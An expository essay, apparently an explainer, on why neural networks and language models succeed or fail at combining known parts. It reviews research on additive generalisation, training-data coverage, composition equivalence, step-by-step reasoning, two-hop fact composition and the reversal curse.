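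Researchers still use Skill-Mix; *Skill Neologisms* (2026) runs it on a small Llama model with GPT-5 as grader. GPT-4's difficulties with five skills are weak evidence about current models, but newer models also do worse when they have to combine skills. *Toward Skill-Native LLMs* (2026), a newer benchmark, tested the same skills alone and in tasks that mix several. All eight commercial models lost accuracy in the mixed tasks, by 4% to 10%, even on logic skills they had nearly mastered alone. As the mixtures became more varied, the largest of these models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, dropped only a few points, and smaller models dropped more.

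### What decides between memorising and sharing

A model can't work out a person's birthday from reusable parts, so if it gets the date right, it must have memorised it. Any large model therefore memorises some facts as well as learning reusable parts. The balance probably depends on repetition in the data, the diversity of the data, the model's capacity and a bias towards simple solutions, though the evidence is stronger for some of these factors than for others.

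Repeating the same text in training makes a model more likely to memorise it. Bengio and colleagues passed 10 to 20 times over their 800,000-word corpus, and one version of their network did worse on new text (a perplexity of 268) than on its training text (182). They had to stop training early to limit this overfitting. They saw no such problem with 14 million words of news and five passes, but because the amount of text and the number of passes both changed, the comparison can't separate their effects. Developers of large models often use each text only once or a few times, and Arora and Goyal note that the loss on training text is then almost equal to the loss on new text. A model could still memorise particular passages, because a few of them would barely change the average loss.

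Limited capacity should lead a model to share parts across sequences. The news network had about 12 million weights, while a complete table of its six-word sequences would need more than 10^25 entries. Bengio and colleagues suggested that a narrow inner layer might force better generalisation, but this was a guess, and their network without the extra connections around that layer also differed in other ways. The larger LLaMA-2 models were better at new combinations, so more capacity doesn't simply mean more memorising.

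The clearest experiment varied the number of skills in each training text. When Zhao and colleagues used only single-skill texts for the extra training, success on single skills from the test group rose from 46% to 87%, but success on sets of three skills rose only from 4% to 5%. Adding texts with two skills raised success on sets of three to 25%, and adding texts with three raised it to 37%. Training on 8,000 texts that included about 2,000 with three skills also improved results more than training on 10,000 texts with one or two. These results support Arora and Goyal's prediction that text using more skills at once has an advantage, but the model had already finished its main training, so they are weaker evidence about learning from scratch.

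The bias towards simple solutions is largely conjecture, and it hasn't been shown to explain what large language models learn. It would be a form of inductive bias, which Reizinger and colleagues observed with strings of *a*s and *b*s. It would favour shared rules because a shared rule usually takes less to describe than a long list of cases. But a simple, reusable rule can be wrong, such as one that treats grass as a sign of a horse. *Information Structure in Mappings* (Conklin, 2025) mentions image classifiers that have trouble recognising a horse anywhere but on grass, because so many of their training photographs showed horses in pastures.

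### What researchers find inside models

A model's success on new combinations is only indirect evidence that it has learned reusable parts. In *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026) looked for these parts in the vectors that networks compute as they process text.

Adding up word vectors would not be enough, because "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" would have the same sum. A network needs some way to record which word plays which role. McCoy and colleagues tested a proposal from 1980s cognitive science, the tensor product representation. It multiplies every number in a word's vector by every number in a role's vector, which gives a grid, and then adds the grids together:

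representation = W(Σ word ⊗ role) + b.

Suppose the roles of subject, verb and object are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The grid for "cats chase dogs" then has the numbers for "cats" in its first column and those for "dogs" in its third. W and b stretch, rotate and shift the result, so the columns are no longer visible, but a network can still use the structure.

The researchers fitted this formula to a network's own vectors, replaced them with the formula's output, and checked whether the correct answers still came out. With suitable roles, the formula worked almost perfectly for small networks that copied, reversed or interleaved lists of letters. McCoy and colleagues then tested the formula on the vectors that seven language models compute for the full stop at the end of a list or sentence. A separately trained decoder could often reconstruct the preceding words in order from these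 vectors, and it did about as well or better with the formula's versions. The seven models included GPT-2-XL and Pythia-12b, which are base models, so such structure can arise from next-token prediction alone. For complex sentences, roles based on word order fitted much better than roles based on grammar.

Since the decoder was a new network, that experiment couldn't show that the language models themselves use the structure. McCoy and colleagues therefore tested GPT-OSS-20b, a post-trained open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, code and English grammar. In every layer, they replaced the model's vectors for the varying part of the input. With roles designed for each task, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the unmodified model's.

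They also edited individual parts. For "The economists stopped the polite tourists", they subtracted the formula's vector for "polite" describing the object and added its vector for "polite" describing the subject. The model then responded as if it had read "The polite economists stopped the tourists". Across 31 kinds of edit, the intended change occurred 90.3% of the time on average. This is good evidence that the model relies on these parts, at least for short, fixed-format tasks where the researchers could specify the roles in advance. They did not study how the network computes the vectors or how the structure develops during training.

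They also fitted the formula without certain pairings, such as the letter C in third place, and then tested it on inputs that contained them. If a network stored "C in third place" as a separate item, unrelated to C in other places, the formula could not work out its vector. It did much better than chance for most networks and tasks, though arithmetic in GPT-OSS was among the exceptions. The networks themselves had trained without any such restriction, so the result concerns how they encode combinations and doesn't show whether they can handle new ones.

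McCoy and colleagues raise a puzzle that follows from that distinction. Networks appear to represent inputs in reusable parts, yet many experiments have found that they handle new combinations of known parts badly. In one experiment the paper cites, networks trained with "hedgehog" only as the subject of a sentence often made errors when it was the object.

McCoy and colleagues suggest this may be because training builds the orderly structure only for combinations that occur in the data. They illustrate it with word2vec, an early method that stores one vector per word in a lookup table. In word2vec, "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives a vector close to the one for "queen". If "queen" were missing from the training text, training would not move its vector there, however regular the rest of the table was. They leave open whether something similar happens in transformers, which compute a new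 vector for each context.

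## When do known parts work in combinations the model never saw?

Suppose a café sells two drinks in two sizes, and a learner has seen three of the four prices:

| | Tea | Coffee |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 2 | 4 |
| Large | 3 | not seen |

Suppose a learner has seen that a small tea costs 2, a large tea 3 and a small coffee 4, but has never seen the price of a large coffee. A simple learner adds the effects of size and drink. Going from small to large adds 1 and going from tea to coffee adds 2, so it predicts that a large coffee costs 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If the café charges 5, the learner has generalised correctly. If large coffees come with an extra shot and cost 7, the learner still predicts 5, just as definitely. Its error on the three known prices is zero in both cases, so it can't detect the mistake from its training data.

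To see where the gap lies, write each price as

price = base + size effect + drink effect + pair effect,

where the pair effect belongs to one combination of size and drink. The pair effect of large coffee doesn't touch any price the learner has seen. It could be 0, 2 or −40 without changing the training loss, so its value depends entirely on the learner's inductive bias.

### What adding up can and can't solve

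Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024) proved in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?* that a broad class of learners sets that unseen pair effect to zero. Their theorem covers kernel models, in which the internal features stay fixed and training adjusts only the weights that turn those features into an output. It also assumes that the similarity between two inputs depends only on how many parts they share. Real neural networks can change their features too, so kernel models are a simplified stand-in for them.

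For an input with parts a and b that appeared together in training, such a model outputs

f₁(a) + f₂(b) + f₁₂(a, b).

The last term lets the model fit any training set, including one of arbitrary café prices. For an unseen pair, that term drops out and the output is f₁(a) + f₂(b), so the model is right only if the correct answer is also a sum of one value for each part. With three or more parts, the model can also add a term for any smaller combination that appeared in training.

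Some tasks that look easy fail this test. Suppose items A and C belong to one group and D and F to another, and the model must judge whether two items belong together. It has learned from other pairs, such as A with B and B with C, and must now judge four new ones. To get them right, f₁(A) + f₂(C) and f₁(D) + f₂(F) must both be above some threshold, and f₁(A) + f₂(F) and f₁(D) + f₂(C) must both be below it. No choice of values works, because the first two sums have the same total as the last two. Ordering tasks can pass the test. To judge which of two people is taller, for example, the model can give each person a height and subtract one from the other.

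Even when the right answer is a sum, the model may miss it. Gradient descent starting from zero finds the smallest weights that fit the data, and this tends to spread the credit over every available feature. Some of the credit for a known answer then goes to the term for that particular pair, which is no help with other pairs. Lippl and Stachenfeld call this a memorisation leak. For one family of addition tasks, they show that the model's answer for an unseen pair is the true sum multiplied by

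m = pS / (1 + (p − 2)S).

Here p is the number of values that appear with every possible partner in training. S measures how strongly the model's features encode each single part. It is 0.5 if they encode only single parts, and at 0.4 a fifth of the encoding represents the pair as a whole. With S = 0.4 and p = 1, m is 0.67, so the model predicts 4 when the true sum is 6. With p = 4, m rises to 0.89 and the prediction rises to 5.3. In the café, a kernel model with S = 0.4 and a freely adjustable base price would fit all three known prices exactly and predict about 4.1 for a large coffee.

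These models can also fail by learning a shortcut. In one task, a context signal determines which of two features decides the answer. Addition can express this rule because every pairing of context and feature occurs in training. But in the hardest version, the context alone gave the right answer for two thirds of the training examples, and many models relied on the context and memorised the remaining third. Depending on its features, each model got either all of the unseen combinations right or none of them.

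Lippl and Stachenfeld found the same patterns in image networks trained in the usual way, including vision transformers. The networks had to add the values of two pictured items, and their answers for unseen pairs were too close to zero by a roughly constant factor. More varied training pairs reduced the error. The error did not differ systematically between unseen values inside and outside the training range, which is another reason to distrust the labels "interpolation" and "extrapolation". On the hardest context task, the networks did worse than chance.

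They did not test language models, and a network that learns new features can in principle do more than add. So I expect additivity by default when the training data doesn't favour learning something richer.

### What the training data has to cover

A learner that knows how to combine parts still needs to learn the parts. Without any coffee prices, the café's customer can't work out the effect of coffee. *Compositional Generalization from First Principles* (Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues, 2023) calls this requirement compositional support, meaning that every value a part takes in the test must also occur somewhere in training.

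Wiedemer and colleagues trained networks to draw two overlapping shapes from descriptions of their position, shape, size and colour. In the training images, one shape stayed at a standard setting while the other varied. They scored the drawings with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. An ordinary network scored 0.95 on new images of the training kind and −0.50 over all combinations. A network with a built-in rule for laying one shape over the other scored 0.96 and 0.95 on the same tests. Both networks had the same training data, so covering every part was not enough by itself. Wiedemer and colleagues' theorem also assumes that the model has the rule for combining parts. They note that for language nobody knows this rule beforehand, so a model must learn it.

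The built-in rule could not make up for missing parts. When the researchers removed a range of horizontal positions for one shape, the network failed in exactly that range. Its overall score dropped only to 0.90, so an average over many tests can hide a complete failure on one kind of input. In another version, where the two shapes were always close together and the front one always hid part of the back one, the score fell to 0.59.

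Examples can also include every part without connecting them all. On a different menu, a small tea costs 2, a large tea 3, a medium juice 4 and an extra-large juice 6. Both drinks and all four sizes appear, but no size appears with both drinks. Adding any number c to the effects of "medium" and "extra-large" and subtracting it from the effect of "juice" keeps every listed price the same, but changes the predicted price of a medium tea by c. The menu is therefore consistent with any price for a medium tea, even if the learner knows that effects add. One more price that links the two groups of sizes, such as the price of a small juice, would determine it.

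*Discovering modular solutions that generalize compositionally* (Schug, Kobayashi and colleagues, 2023) proves a similar result for networks that combine modules, which are reusable sets of weights. In the paper's example with six modules, the training tasks combine module 1 with 2, 2 with 3, 4 with 5 and 5 with 6. A network can fit all of these perfectly and still fail to combine 1 with 6, because no training task forces it to arrange modules 1 to 3 consistently with modules 4 to 6. Adding tasks that combine 3 with 4 fixes this. Under the paper's conditions, the number of training combinations only has to grow in proportion to the number of modules, although the number of possible combinations grows exponentially.

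One of those conditions, that the network must not have much more capacity than the task needs, seems problematic for large language models. A network with a spare module for every training task could fit each task separately without learning what the tasks share.

Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that larger networks generalised better to new combinations when they had enough training data. The networks were ordinary feedforward networks with no built-in modules. Each task combined a few modules from a larger pool, and the network received a description of the combination along with the input. With enough training tasks, the networks did almost perfectly on held-out combinations, and the number of tasks they needed grew more slowly than the number of possible tasks. It made little difference whether the description was a sentence,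 a list of numbers or a set of worked examples, though some forms needed a larger network.

Redhardt and colleagues offer an explanation based on network size. They prove that a network can approximate the whole family of tasks with a number of neurons proportional to the number of modules, whereas memorising every combination takes exponentially more. As the pool of modules grows, the general solution therefore needs far fewer neurons than memorisation. The proof shows that a compact solution exists, but whether training will find it is an open question. On that, they can only point to other evidence that such training tends to favour simple solutions.

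They also varied coverage directly, with 16 modules combined in threes. Leaving a module out of training hurt generalisation, and so did keeping groups of modules apart. Generalisation also dropped noticeably when a few modules were rare, but not when a few were much more common than the rest. They suspect that a network can easily memorise the few cases where a rare module occurs. If this carries over to text, a model should recombine common words and operations more reliably than rare ones, even when all of them appear in the corpus.

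The ordinary network in the shapes experiment failed, while those of Redhardt and colleagues succeeded. The most likely reason is that the Redhardt networks trained on a wider spread of combinations, though the tasks also differed. One full row and one full column contain every part but give a network very little information about how the parts interact. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) likewise found in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* that the diversity of the data, rather than the amount, drives success on new combinations in vision models.

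An experiment with simulated robots shows how much the choice of combinations can matter. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Compositional Generalization in Sequential Robot Tasks*, had a robot put one of four objects into one of four containers and then press one of four buttons, which makes 64 tasks. They always included every object, container and button in training, and kept the total number of demonstrations the same:

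| Training tasks | Loss on trained tasks | Loss on unseen tasks | Success on unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0065 | 0.0342 | 0.8% |
| 8 | 0.0066 | 0.0155 | 23.9% |
| 16 | 0.0067 | 0.0076 | 82.3% |

The loss on trained tasks is nearly the same in every row, so it can't be used to predict which robot will fail. With few training tasks, success on an unseen task depended on how many of its pairs (object with container, object with button, container with button) had appeared in training. Wang and colleagues therefore chose 16 tasks that contain every such pair exactly once. A robot trained on these tasks had a 78.2% success rate on the other 48, compared with 78.6% overall for a robot trained on all 64.

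They also found that sparse training often left the separate skills intact. Fine-tuning with a single demonstration per task raised success from 0.4% to 54.7%. One demonstration is too little to teach a robot to grasp and place objects from scratch, so the robot had apparently already learned the movements but couldn't select the right ones when the instruction was unfamiliar.

Pairs were enough here because the three choices were independent. In tasks where more parts interact, the training data may need to cover larger combinations. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to avoid this for images. Someone who has never seen a peacock eating rice can imagine it from a chicken eating rice, because both birds have beaks and the interaction is between beak and rice. Kong and colleagues prove that a model can handle a new combination if each of its lower-level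 interactions has occurred in some training example, not necessarily the same one. In the café, a learner might know what an extra shot costs from other drinks. If it also knew that large coffees contain one, it could predict 7. Discovering those lower-level parts is difficult, and Kong and colleagues can guarantee it only under strong assumptions about how the images are generated.

### Putting known functions in a new order

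In language and code, order also matters. The classic test is SCAN, which Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced in *Generalization without systematicity*. A network reads commands such as "jump twice and run" and must write the actions JUMP JUMP RUN. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) summarises the results for the recurrent networks of the time, which were almost perfect when the test commands were a random sample but did very badly when the test used longer action sequences or put a word they had learned on its own into a larger command. A review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), gives the contrast as 100% accuracy against 12.5%.

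Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues later trained small transformers to apply sequences of simple functions to strings of tokens (*Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, 2023), and other researchers varied the functions or the length of the sequences. Models that had to answer directly generalised perfectly in some of these studies and poorly in others.

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trace much of this disagreement to the choice of test combinations. They criticise the field for relying on a few splits between training and test data, chosen ad hoc and often at random. One of their examples is *Faith and Fate*, a widely cited 2023 study of the limits of transformers by Dziri and colleagues.

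Their own experiments use two sets of six functions on strings of letters. One set contains random substitution tables, each replacing every letter with another. The other contains ordinary string operations: sort the letters, join two strings, keep only the vowels, move each letter one place along the alphabet, list the distinct letters of two strings, and return the most frequent letter. The prompt names a sequence of two to six functions and gives an input. "Direct" models learn to write only the final result, while "step-by-step" models also write the result after each function.

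The main models were small three-layer transformers. They trained on 80% of the possible sequences until they made no errors on the training data, and they were 90% to 100% accurate when a trained sequence came with a new string. The test used the other 20% of sequences.

On substitution tables, the direct models scored exactly 0% at every length from two to six functions. Step-by-step models were nearly perfect. On string operations, the direct models did far better, particularly with four to six functions. The direct models became nearly perfect on both tasks when the researchers added a seventh function that does nothing and used it to pad the sequences.

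Pruthi and colleagues explain this with composition equivalence. Two sequences of functions are equivalent over a set of inputs if they give the same output for every input in the set. For example, sorting the string "hbd" gives "bdh", and then moving each letter one place forward in the alphabet gives "cei". Moving the letters first gives "ice", which also sorts to "cei". The two orders agree unless the string contains a z, which wraps round to a. A model trained on one order can therefore answer correctly for the other by treating it as the same task, without working out what either function does. A function that does nothing creates exact equivalences, since moving it around never changes the result, but random substitution tables almost never create any.

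The researchers then controlled this directly for sequences of six string operations. They compared every pair of sequences on 1,000 inputs, linked any two that agreed at least 1% of the time, and treated each linked group as one class. They changed how many test sequences had a member of their class in training and kept the size of the test constant:

| Test sequences with an equivalent in training | 0% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 70% | 100% |
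|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of direct models | 0.4% | 6.2% | 10.0% | 22.0% | 44.9% | 78.2% |

So nearly all of the apparent success came from sequences whose overall effect had already appeared in training. The strict 1% threshold matters because when Pruthi and colleagues linked only sequences that agreed at least 95% of the time, many partial equivalents remained in training, and accuracy with "0% shared" was 84% as a result.

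The effect in this table may not come from equivalence alone. In the two classes that Pruthi and colleagues describe, most sequences end with the same few functions, so holding out a whole class also leaves a gap in coverage by keeping certain endings out of training. The result on substitution tables avoids this problem because it came from random splits in which no two sequences were equivalent.

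A shortage of layers is also unlikely to explain that result. A sequence of two substitutions needs only two lookups, and models with 12 layers showed the same pattern as those with three. Memorising may have been too easy. There are 720 orders of the six tables, and the 576 used for training amount to fewer than 15,000 letter replacements. A network with roughly half a million weights can store each order as a separate cipher, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the two-step method. A large language model can't store every combination separately, because its training corpus contains far too many.

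Pruthi and colleagues think equivalence also explains why Ramesh and colleagues found that direct models had limited but real success on substitution tables. The Ramesh study probably averaged over trained and untrained sequences, and it padded sequences with a function that does nothing. Pruthi and colleagues propose a stricter definition, under which a test combination counts as unseen only if its overall effect differs from that of every combination in training.

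They also varied module coverage, or how closely the training data matches the test data in where each function appears and which functions it appears next to. They measure the match in positions with the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the training frequencies from the test frequencies, averaged over all positions. If a function comes first in half of the test sequences but only a tenth of the training sequences, it contributes 0.5 × log 5, or about 0.8, at that position. If it never comes first in training, the divergence is infinite.

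As this divergence grew, accuracy fell steadily for both direct and step-by-step models, and it fell faster for string operations, where equivalent sequences encourage shortcuts. Skewed sampling also left fewer distinct sequences to train on, 50 instead of 360 in the most skewed case, so the researchers ran controls with equally few sequences but no skew. After this correction, the effect of position was smaller for string operations but still present, and for substitution tables it accounted for almost the whole decline. Changing which functions appeared next to each other reduced accuracy less for models trained on substitution tables, except when some pairs were missing altogether.

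These are toy models, but equivalence mattered in larger ones too. A fine-tuned version of Gemma 3 1B, a small pretrained model from Google, also did better on string operations as the share of equivalents grew. For a more realistic case, Pruthi and colleagues used Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, and LiveCodeBench, a benchmark in which a model reads a program and predicts its output. Each programming problem in the benchmark has several solutions, which are different programs with the same overall effect.

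The researchers picked nine problems with six solutions each. The fine-tuning data included four of the six solutions for none, five or all nine of the problems, and the researchers tested the model on the remaining solutions. Accuracy rose substantially on problems with solutions in the fine-tuning data. It barely improved on the others, except for a few such as minLength. The pattern held when the researchers replaced the function names with random strings, so the model was not just recognising names.

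This case is weaker evidence than the small experiments, as Pruthi and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody controlled which operations the programs used or in what order, and two solutions to one problem may share more than their overall effect. The case does show that a coding benchmark can overstate a model's ability to run unfamiliar programs if the model's training data contains other solutions to the same problems.

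### What writing out the steps repairs

If one substitution table turns a into q and a second turns q into f, a direct model has to work out q internally, without writing it, to get from a to f. The same difficulty arises when a question joins two stored facts. A step-by-step model writes q into its context, so the next step is a single lookup that it has practised many times. Writing out the steps thus turns one new combination into several familiar predictions, which is why it raised accuracy on new orders of substitution tables from zero to nearly perfect.

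Working step by step doesn't make up for poor coverage in the training data. The model still has to choose the right function at each step and apply it in the right place, and it learned to do this from sequences of a certain length and arrangement. When Pruthi and colleagues trained on sequences of one length and tested on others, step-by-step models did well only near the training length. Their accuracy fell as the functions' positions and neighbours differed more from those in training. Models that encode the distance between tokens did better under such changes than models that encode each token's absolute position, especially on substitution tables.

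Models can also give the right answer after writing wrong steps. With string operations, step-by-step models often gave the correct final string after incorrect intermediate ones, so they must have had another way to reach it. With substitution tables, where equivalences offer no such shortcut, the final answer was right exactly as often as all the written steps were. So a correct answer is poor evidence that the written reasoning produced it, at least where shortcuts exist.

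These models were tiny and were trained only on six functions applied to short strings. A large model trains on reasoning of many lengths and arrangements, so its training may cover a request well that a toy model's training covers badly. The results of Redhardt and colleagues suggest that scale and variety together can close gaps that look permanent in a small experiment. I take the toy experiments as evidence that coverage limits written reasoning, but they don't show where that limit lies for any commercial model.

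### Whether the parts survive inside the network

If success depends on coverage, which nobody can measure in a web-scale corpus, it would help to detect likely failures from the network's internal activity. Redhardt and colleagues trained a linear decoder to identify the modules in a task from that activity. The better the decoder did, the better the network handled new combinations, and this relationship was close across data sizes, network sizes and forms of task description. Some networks received the list of modules directly as input, but in those that failed, the decoder could no longer recover the list from the deeper layers. So giving a network a clear description of the parts is not enough if its deeper layers don't preserve that information.

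The link also appeared, but was weaker, in four image generators given prompts such as a panda with melons for eyes wearing a Hawaiian shirt. How well a decoder could identify the requested parts accounted for 49% to 76% of the variation in success across types of prompt.

*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (An and Du, 2026) applies a related measure, homomorphism error, to small transformers trained from scratch on commands like those in SCAN. A homomorphism is a mapping that preserves how things combine. If a network has one, a single operation for "twice" should turn its vector for "jump" into its vector for "jump twice", and do the same for "walk" and "look". The homomorphism error is the average distance between the vector such an operation produces and the network's actual vector.

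The test commands had 5 to 12 actions, more than any in training. Going from 1 layer to 10 barely changed the networks' accuracy, which stayed between about 40% and 60%. Networks trained only on single-action commands did worse and had two to three times the homomorphism error, because those commands contain no examples of "then" joining two actions. Once the training data included two-action commands, adding longer ones helped little.

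When An and Du inserted meaningless words into the training commands, the error for words like "twice" rose and accuracy fell. Across noise levels, a curve based on the error accounted for 73% of the variation in accuracy. The fit was strong, but the effect was small, with average accuracy falling only from about 47% to 42%. Training the network to reduce this error as well, by adding it to the training loss, gave a small but statistically significant gain in accuracy.

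The version of the measure that An and Du add to the training loss could reach zero error whatever the network had learned about the meaning of "twice". They get a vector for "jump twice" by averaging the network's vectors for "jump" and "twice". In this version the operation receives both vectors, so it only has to average them. The correlation with accuracy may still be useful, but the gain from training doesn't show that the network learned to combine parts in a more orderly way.

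## Why can a model know two facts and fail to join them?

Suppose a model's training text states in one place that Ana's mother is Bea, and in another that Bea was born in Cork. "Where was Ana's mother born?" is then a two-hop question, because answering it requires both stored facts. Bea, whom the question never names, is the bridge between them. To answer immediately, the model has to do two lookups in a single pass through its network, first from "Ana" and "mother" to Bea, and then from Bea and "born" to Cork.

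The order matters because a transformer is a stack of layers, and each layer works on the output of the layers below it. If the network finds Bea in layer 20, but the weights that link Bea to Cork are in layer 10, it can't use that link because layer 10 has already run.

*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (Balesni, Korbak and Evans, 2024) tested whether chat models can join two facts they have just learned. The researchers fine-tuned four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, on invented facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. The training data also included the two-hop question and its answer for 450 such chains, but only the two separate facts for another 243. The models recalled the facts in those 243 chains perfectly, and they could usually name the city if they first wrote that Russ's spouse was Hay. When they had to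 give the city alone, they did no better than chance. The researchers could measure the loss in two of the models, and it was about the same on the correct cities as on cities shuffled at random.

### The second copy of a fact

To look for the cause, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer from scratch in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. They used an artificial world of 2,000 entities with 20 facts each. The training data contained every fact on its own, plus two-hop examples, which join two facts, built from 95% of the facts. The other 5% appeared only on their own.

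After about 14,000 training steps, the model was over 99% accurate on its training data but had reached at most 9.2% on new two-hop questions about the 95%. The researchers kept training for about 50 times as long, and accuracy on those questions rose to almost 100%, a kind of late generalisation known as grokking. On questions built from the other 5%, accuracy was still zero after 2 million steps. Nearly all the bridges in those questions had already served as bridges in examples that used other facts about them. So the model had learned to join particular facts, but it couldn't join other facts about the same entity.

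To see why, Wang and colleagues replaced internal vectors one at a time with vectors from a different input and checked whether the answer changed. In the trained model, the lower layers identified the bridge by layer 5 of 8, and the upper layers then looked up the second fact. The lower layers also identified the bridge in the questions the model got wrong, but the upper layers had no copy of the second fact. Training on "Bea was born in Cork" by itself only requires the lower layers to store the fact. A two-hop example that uses the fact as its second step pushes training to store it in the upper layers as well.

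The model may eventually build these second copies because they reduce how much it has to store. With 7.2 two-hop examples per fact, memorising everything separately means storing about 314,000 items, while two copies of every fact take at most 80,000. Weight decay, a common training method that keeps weights small, favours the more compact solution. Grokking came sooner with stronger weight decay, and also with more two-hop examples per fact.

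Two other experiments support this explanation. In one, the model compared two entities, for example by age. It could look up both facts side by side in the lower layers, so it needed only one copy of each, and it succeeded even with facts that had never appeared in a comparison. In the other, the top four layers used the same weights as the bottom four, which made every fact available in both halves. This model slowly learned to answer two-hop questions about the remaining 5%. But long training doesn't guarantee such a mechanism. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) found that grokking and the formation of such a mechanism can each happen without the other.

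The results from chat models are harder to explain this way. Balesni and colleagues trained the first fact of each pair into the lower layers of Llama 3 and the second into higher ones, and the model still failed to combine them. Yet models often succeeded when they had learned one of the facts in pretraining. After fine-tuning on the statement that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, for example, a model could often name the creator of Kevin's favourite language. The fact about Python's creator was probably used in many ways in the pretraining text, including as a second step. But the layer experiment suggests that having a fact in the right layers isn't enough. Those layers may also need to receive the bridge in a form they can use.

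### Passing the bridge on as a word

*Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested this directly. It also addressed a gap in earlier experiments, including those of Wang and colleagues, which trained models to predict only the answer in each example, whereas language models train on every token.

Their artificial world has two separate graphs, A and B, with 500 entities each and ten facts per entity. The training data contains all 10,000 facts as short sentences, plus 10,000 two-hop sentences such as "Ana's mother's birthplace is Cork". All the two-hop sentences come from graph A, so no entity in graph B serves as a bridge in training. The test consists of two-hop questions about graph B.

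Three existing designs never got more than 1.2% of these questions right, whether they trained on every token or on answers alone. They were a standard eight-layer transformer, a looped transformer that runs the same four layers twice, and a newer looped design called DiscoLoop. Looping should remove the need for a second copy of each fact, because it makes every fact available to both hops. But it may also need more two-hop examples. Graph A had only two per fact, while the weight-sharing experiment above had 12.6. With four per fact, the standard and looped transformers still never exceeded 7.2%.

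Zhang and Chen then built a family of looped models called Baton, which differ in how they pass the bridge from the first run through the layers to the second. Baton converts the model's prediction of the bridge back into a token vector, the form in which words enter the network. If the first run predicts "Bea", the second run receives almost the same vector as if someone had typed "Bea". When they trained on answers alone, two of the three versions reached 99% to 100% on graph B and stayed close to that level.

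The form of the bridge was critical. In one test, the researchers passed on the network's internal vector without converting it. In the first run, the network still identified the right bridge for at least 99.9% of the questions, but accuracy on graph B was only about 2%. In the second run, it could look up Bea's birthplace from the word "Bea", but not from an internal vector that stood for her. This might also be why moving facts to higher layers didn't help Llama 3.

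DiscoLoop converts its predictions in a similar way, but also feeds its first guess at the answer into the second run. In Zhang and Chen's experiments, it learned to copy that guess instead of using the bridge. When they prevented this copying in a simpler version of the task, it scored 97% and 100% on unseen bridges in two training runs. The DiscoLoop paper had reported success without this change, and Zhang and Chen could not determine why their results differed.

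### What changes when every token is a target

In ordinary next-token training, the correct prediction after "Ana's mother's" is "birthplace". But one version, Baton-H, passes its prediction at this point to a second run as the bridge, so the prediction has to be "Bea". The loss rewards "birthplace", so the second run receives the wrong word. Baton-H scored 0% on graph B. When the researchers removed this target from the two-hop sentences, its accuracy peaked at 93% but later fell to 6%.

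Another version, Baton-Q₀, avoids the conflict by working out the bridge in a separate stream of vectors that has no targets of its own. It learned to answer questions about graph B, but its accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell to 49%. When trained on answers alone, it ended at 99%.

One possible reason for the decline is that the model memorises accidents of the training set. Bea has ten facts, so any of ten relations could follow "Ana's mother's", but the training set typically contains only about two of them. To test this, Zhang and Chen split the gradient into three parts. For each possible next token, it is

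q − y = (q − r) + (r − p) + (p − y).

Here q is the model's probability for the token, and y is 1 if the token came next and 0 if it didn't. The token's frequency after that context in the training set is p, and r is the probability from a reference predictor that treats all entities alike. Suppose the model gives "birthplace" a probability of 0.2, the training set has it half the time, and it comes next in this sentence. Then

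0.2 − 1 = (0.2 − 0.1) + (0.1 − 0.5) + (0.5 − 1).

The term (q − r) moves the model towards the general pattern, and (r − p) moves it towards the accidental frequencies of this training set. The last term is noise from seeing one sentence at a time, and it averages to zero. The researchers removed the terms by replacing the next word, wherever the context left it uncertain, with a set of target probabilities:

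| Target where the next word is uncertain | Peak accuracy on graph B | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The actual next word | 78% | 49% |
| Training frequencies (no noise) | 93% | 73% |
| Reference probabilities (no noise or accidental frequencies) | 93% | 58% |
| None (answers only) | 99% | 99% |

These are averages of six training runs, and individual runs varied a lot. With ordinary targets, final accuracy ranged from 14% to 86%. Noise seems to cause some of the decline, but accuracy still declined without it, and removing the accidental frequencies as well did not improve accuracy further.

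The target after "Ana's mother's" matters most. Removing only this target and using reference probabilities everywhere else gave a final accuracy of 99%. Adding it to training on answers alone gave 37%. Removing it from ordinary training helped less, giving 61%, so other targets must also lower accuracy.

Late in training, the models could still recall each individual fact in graph B, and they usually found the right bridge. Supplying the correct bridge raised accuracy by at most 18 percentage points, so the failure was in the second lookup. Because the weights are shared, a target at one position can disturb what happens at another, but Zhang and Chen don't know how it does so here. Changing the weight decay, the learning rate or another optimiser setting did not reliably prevent the decline.

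These models have only a few million weights and read sentences in one fixed format, whereas real text states facts in many ways and uses many of them as the second step in an inference. With rotary position encoding, a common method in current language models, accuracy often declined even when the models were trained only on the answer. The experiments show that training on every token can undo a model's ability to join facts, but whether this happens in large language models is still unknown.

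### Facts that work in one direction

A model can also fail to use a single fact when the question reverses it. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented statements such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". When they asked who directed it, the model never gave the right name, and it gave that name no more probability than a random one. When the training sentences put the description first, the model could name the right person from the description 96.7% of the time, but it could almost never give the description from the name.

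One simple explanation is the direction of prediction. The training sentence teaches the model to predict the film from "Daphne Barrington", but not the name from the film, and in this experiment learning one direction did not improve the other. Adding other facts in both orders didn't help, nor did rewording each statement 30 times.

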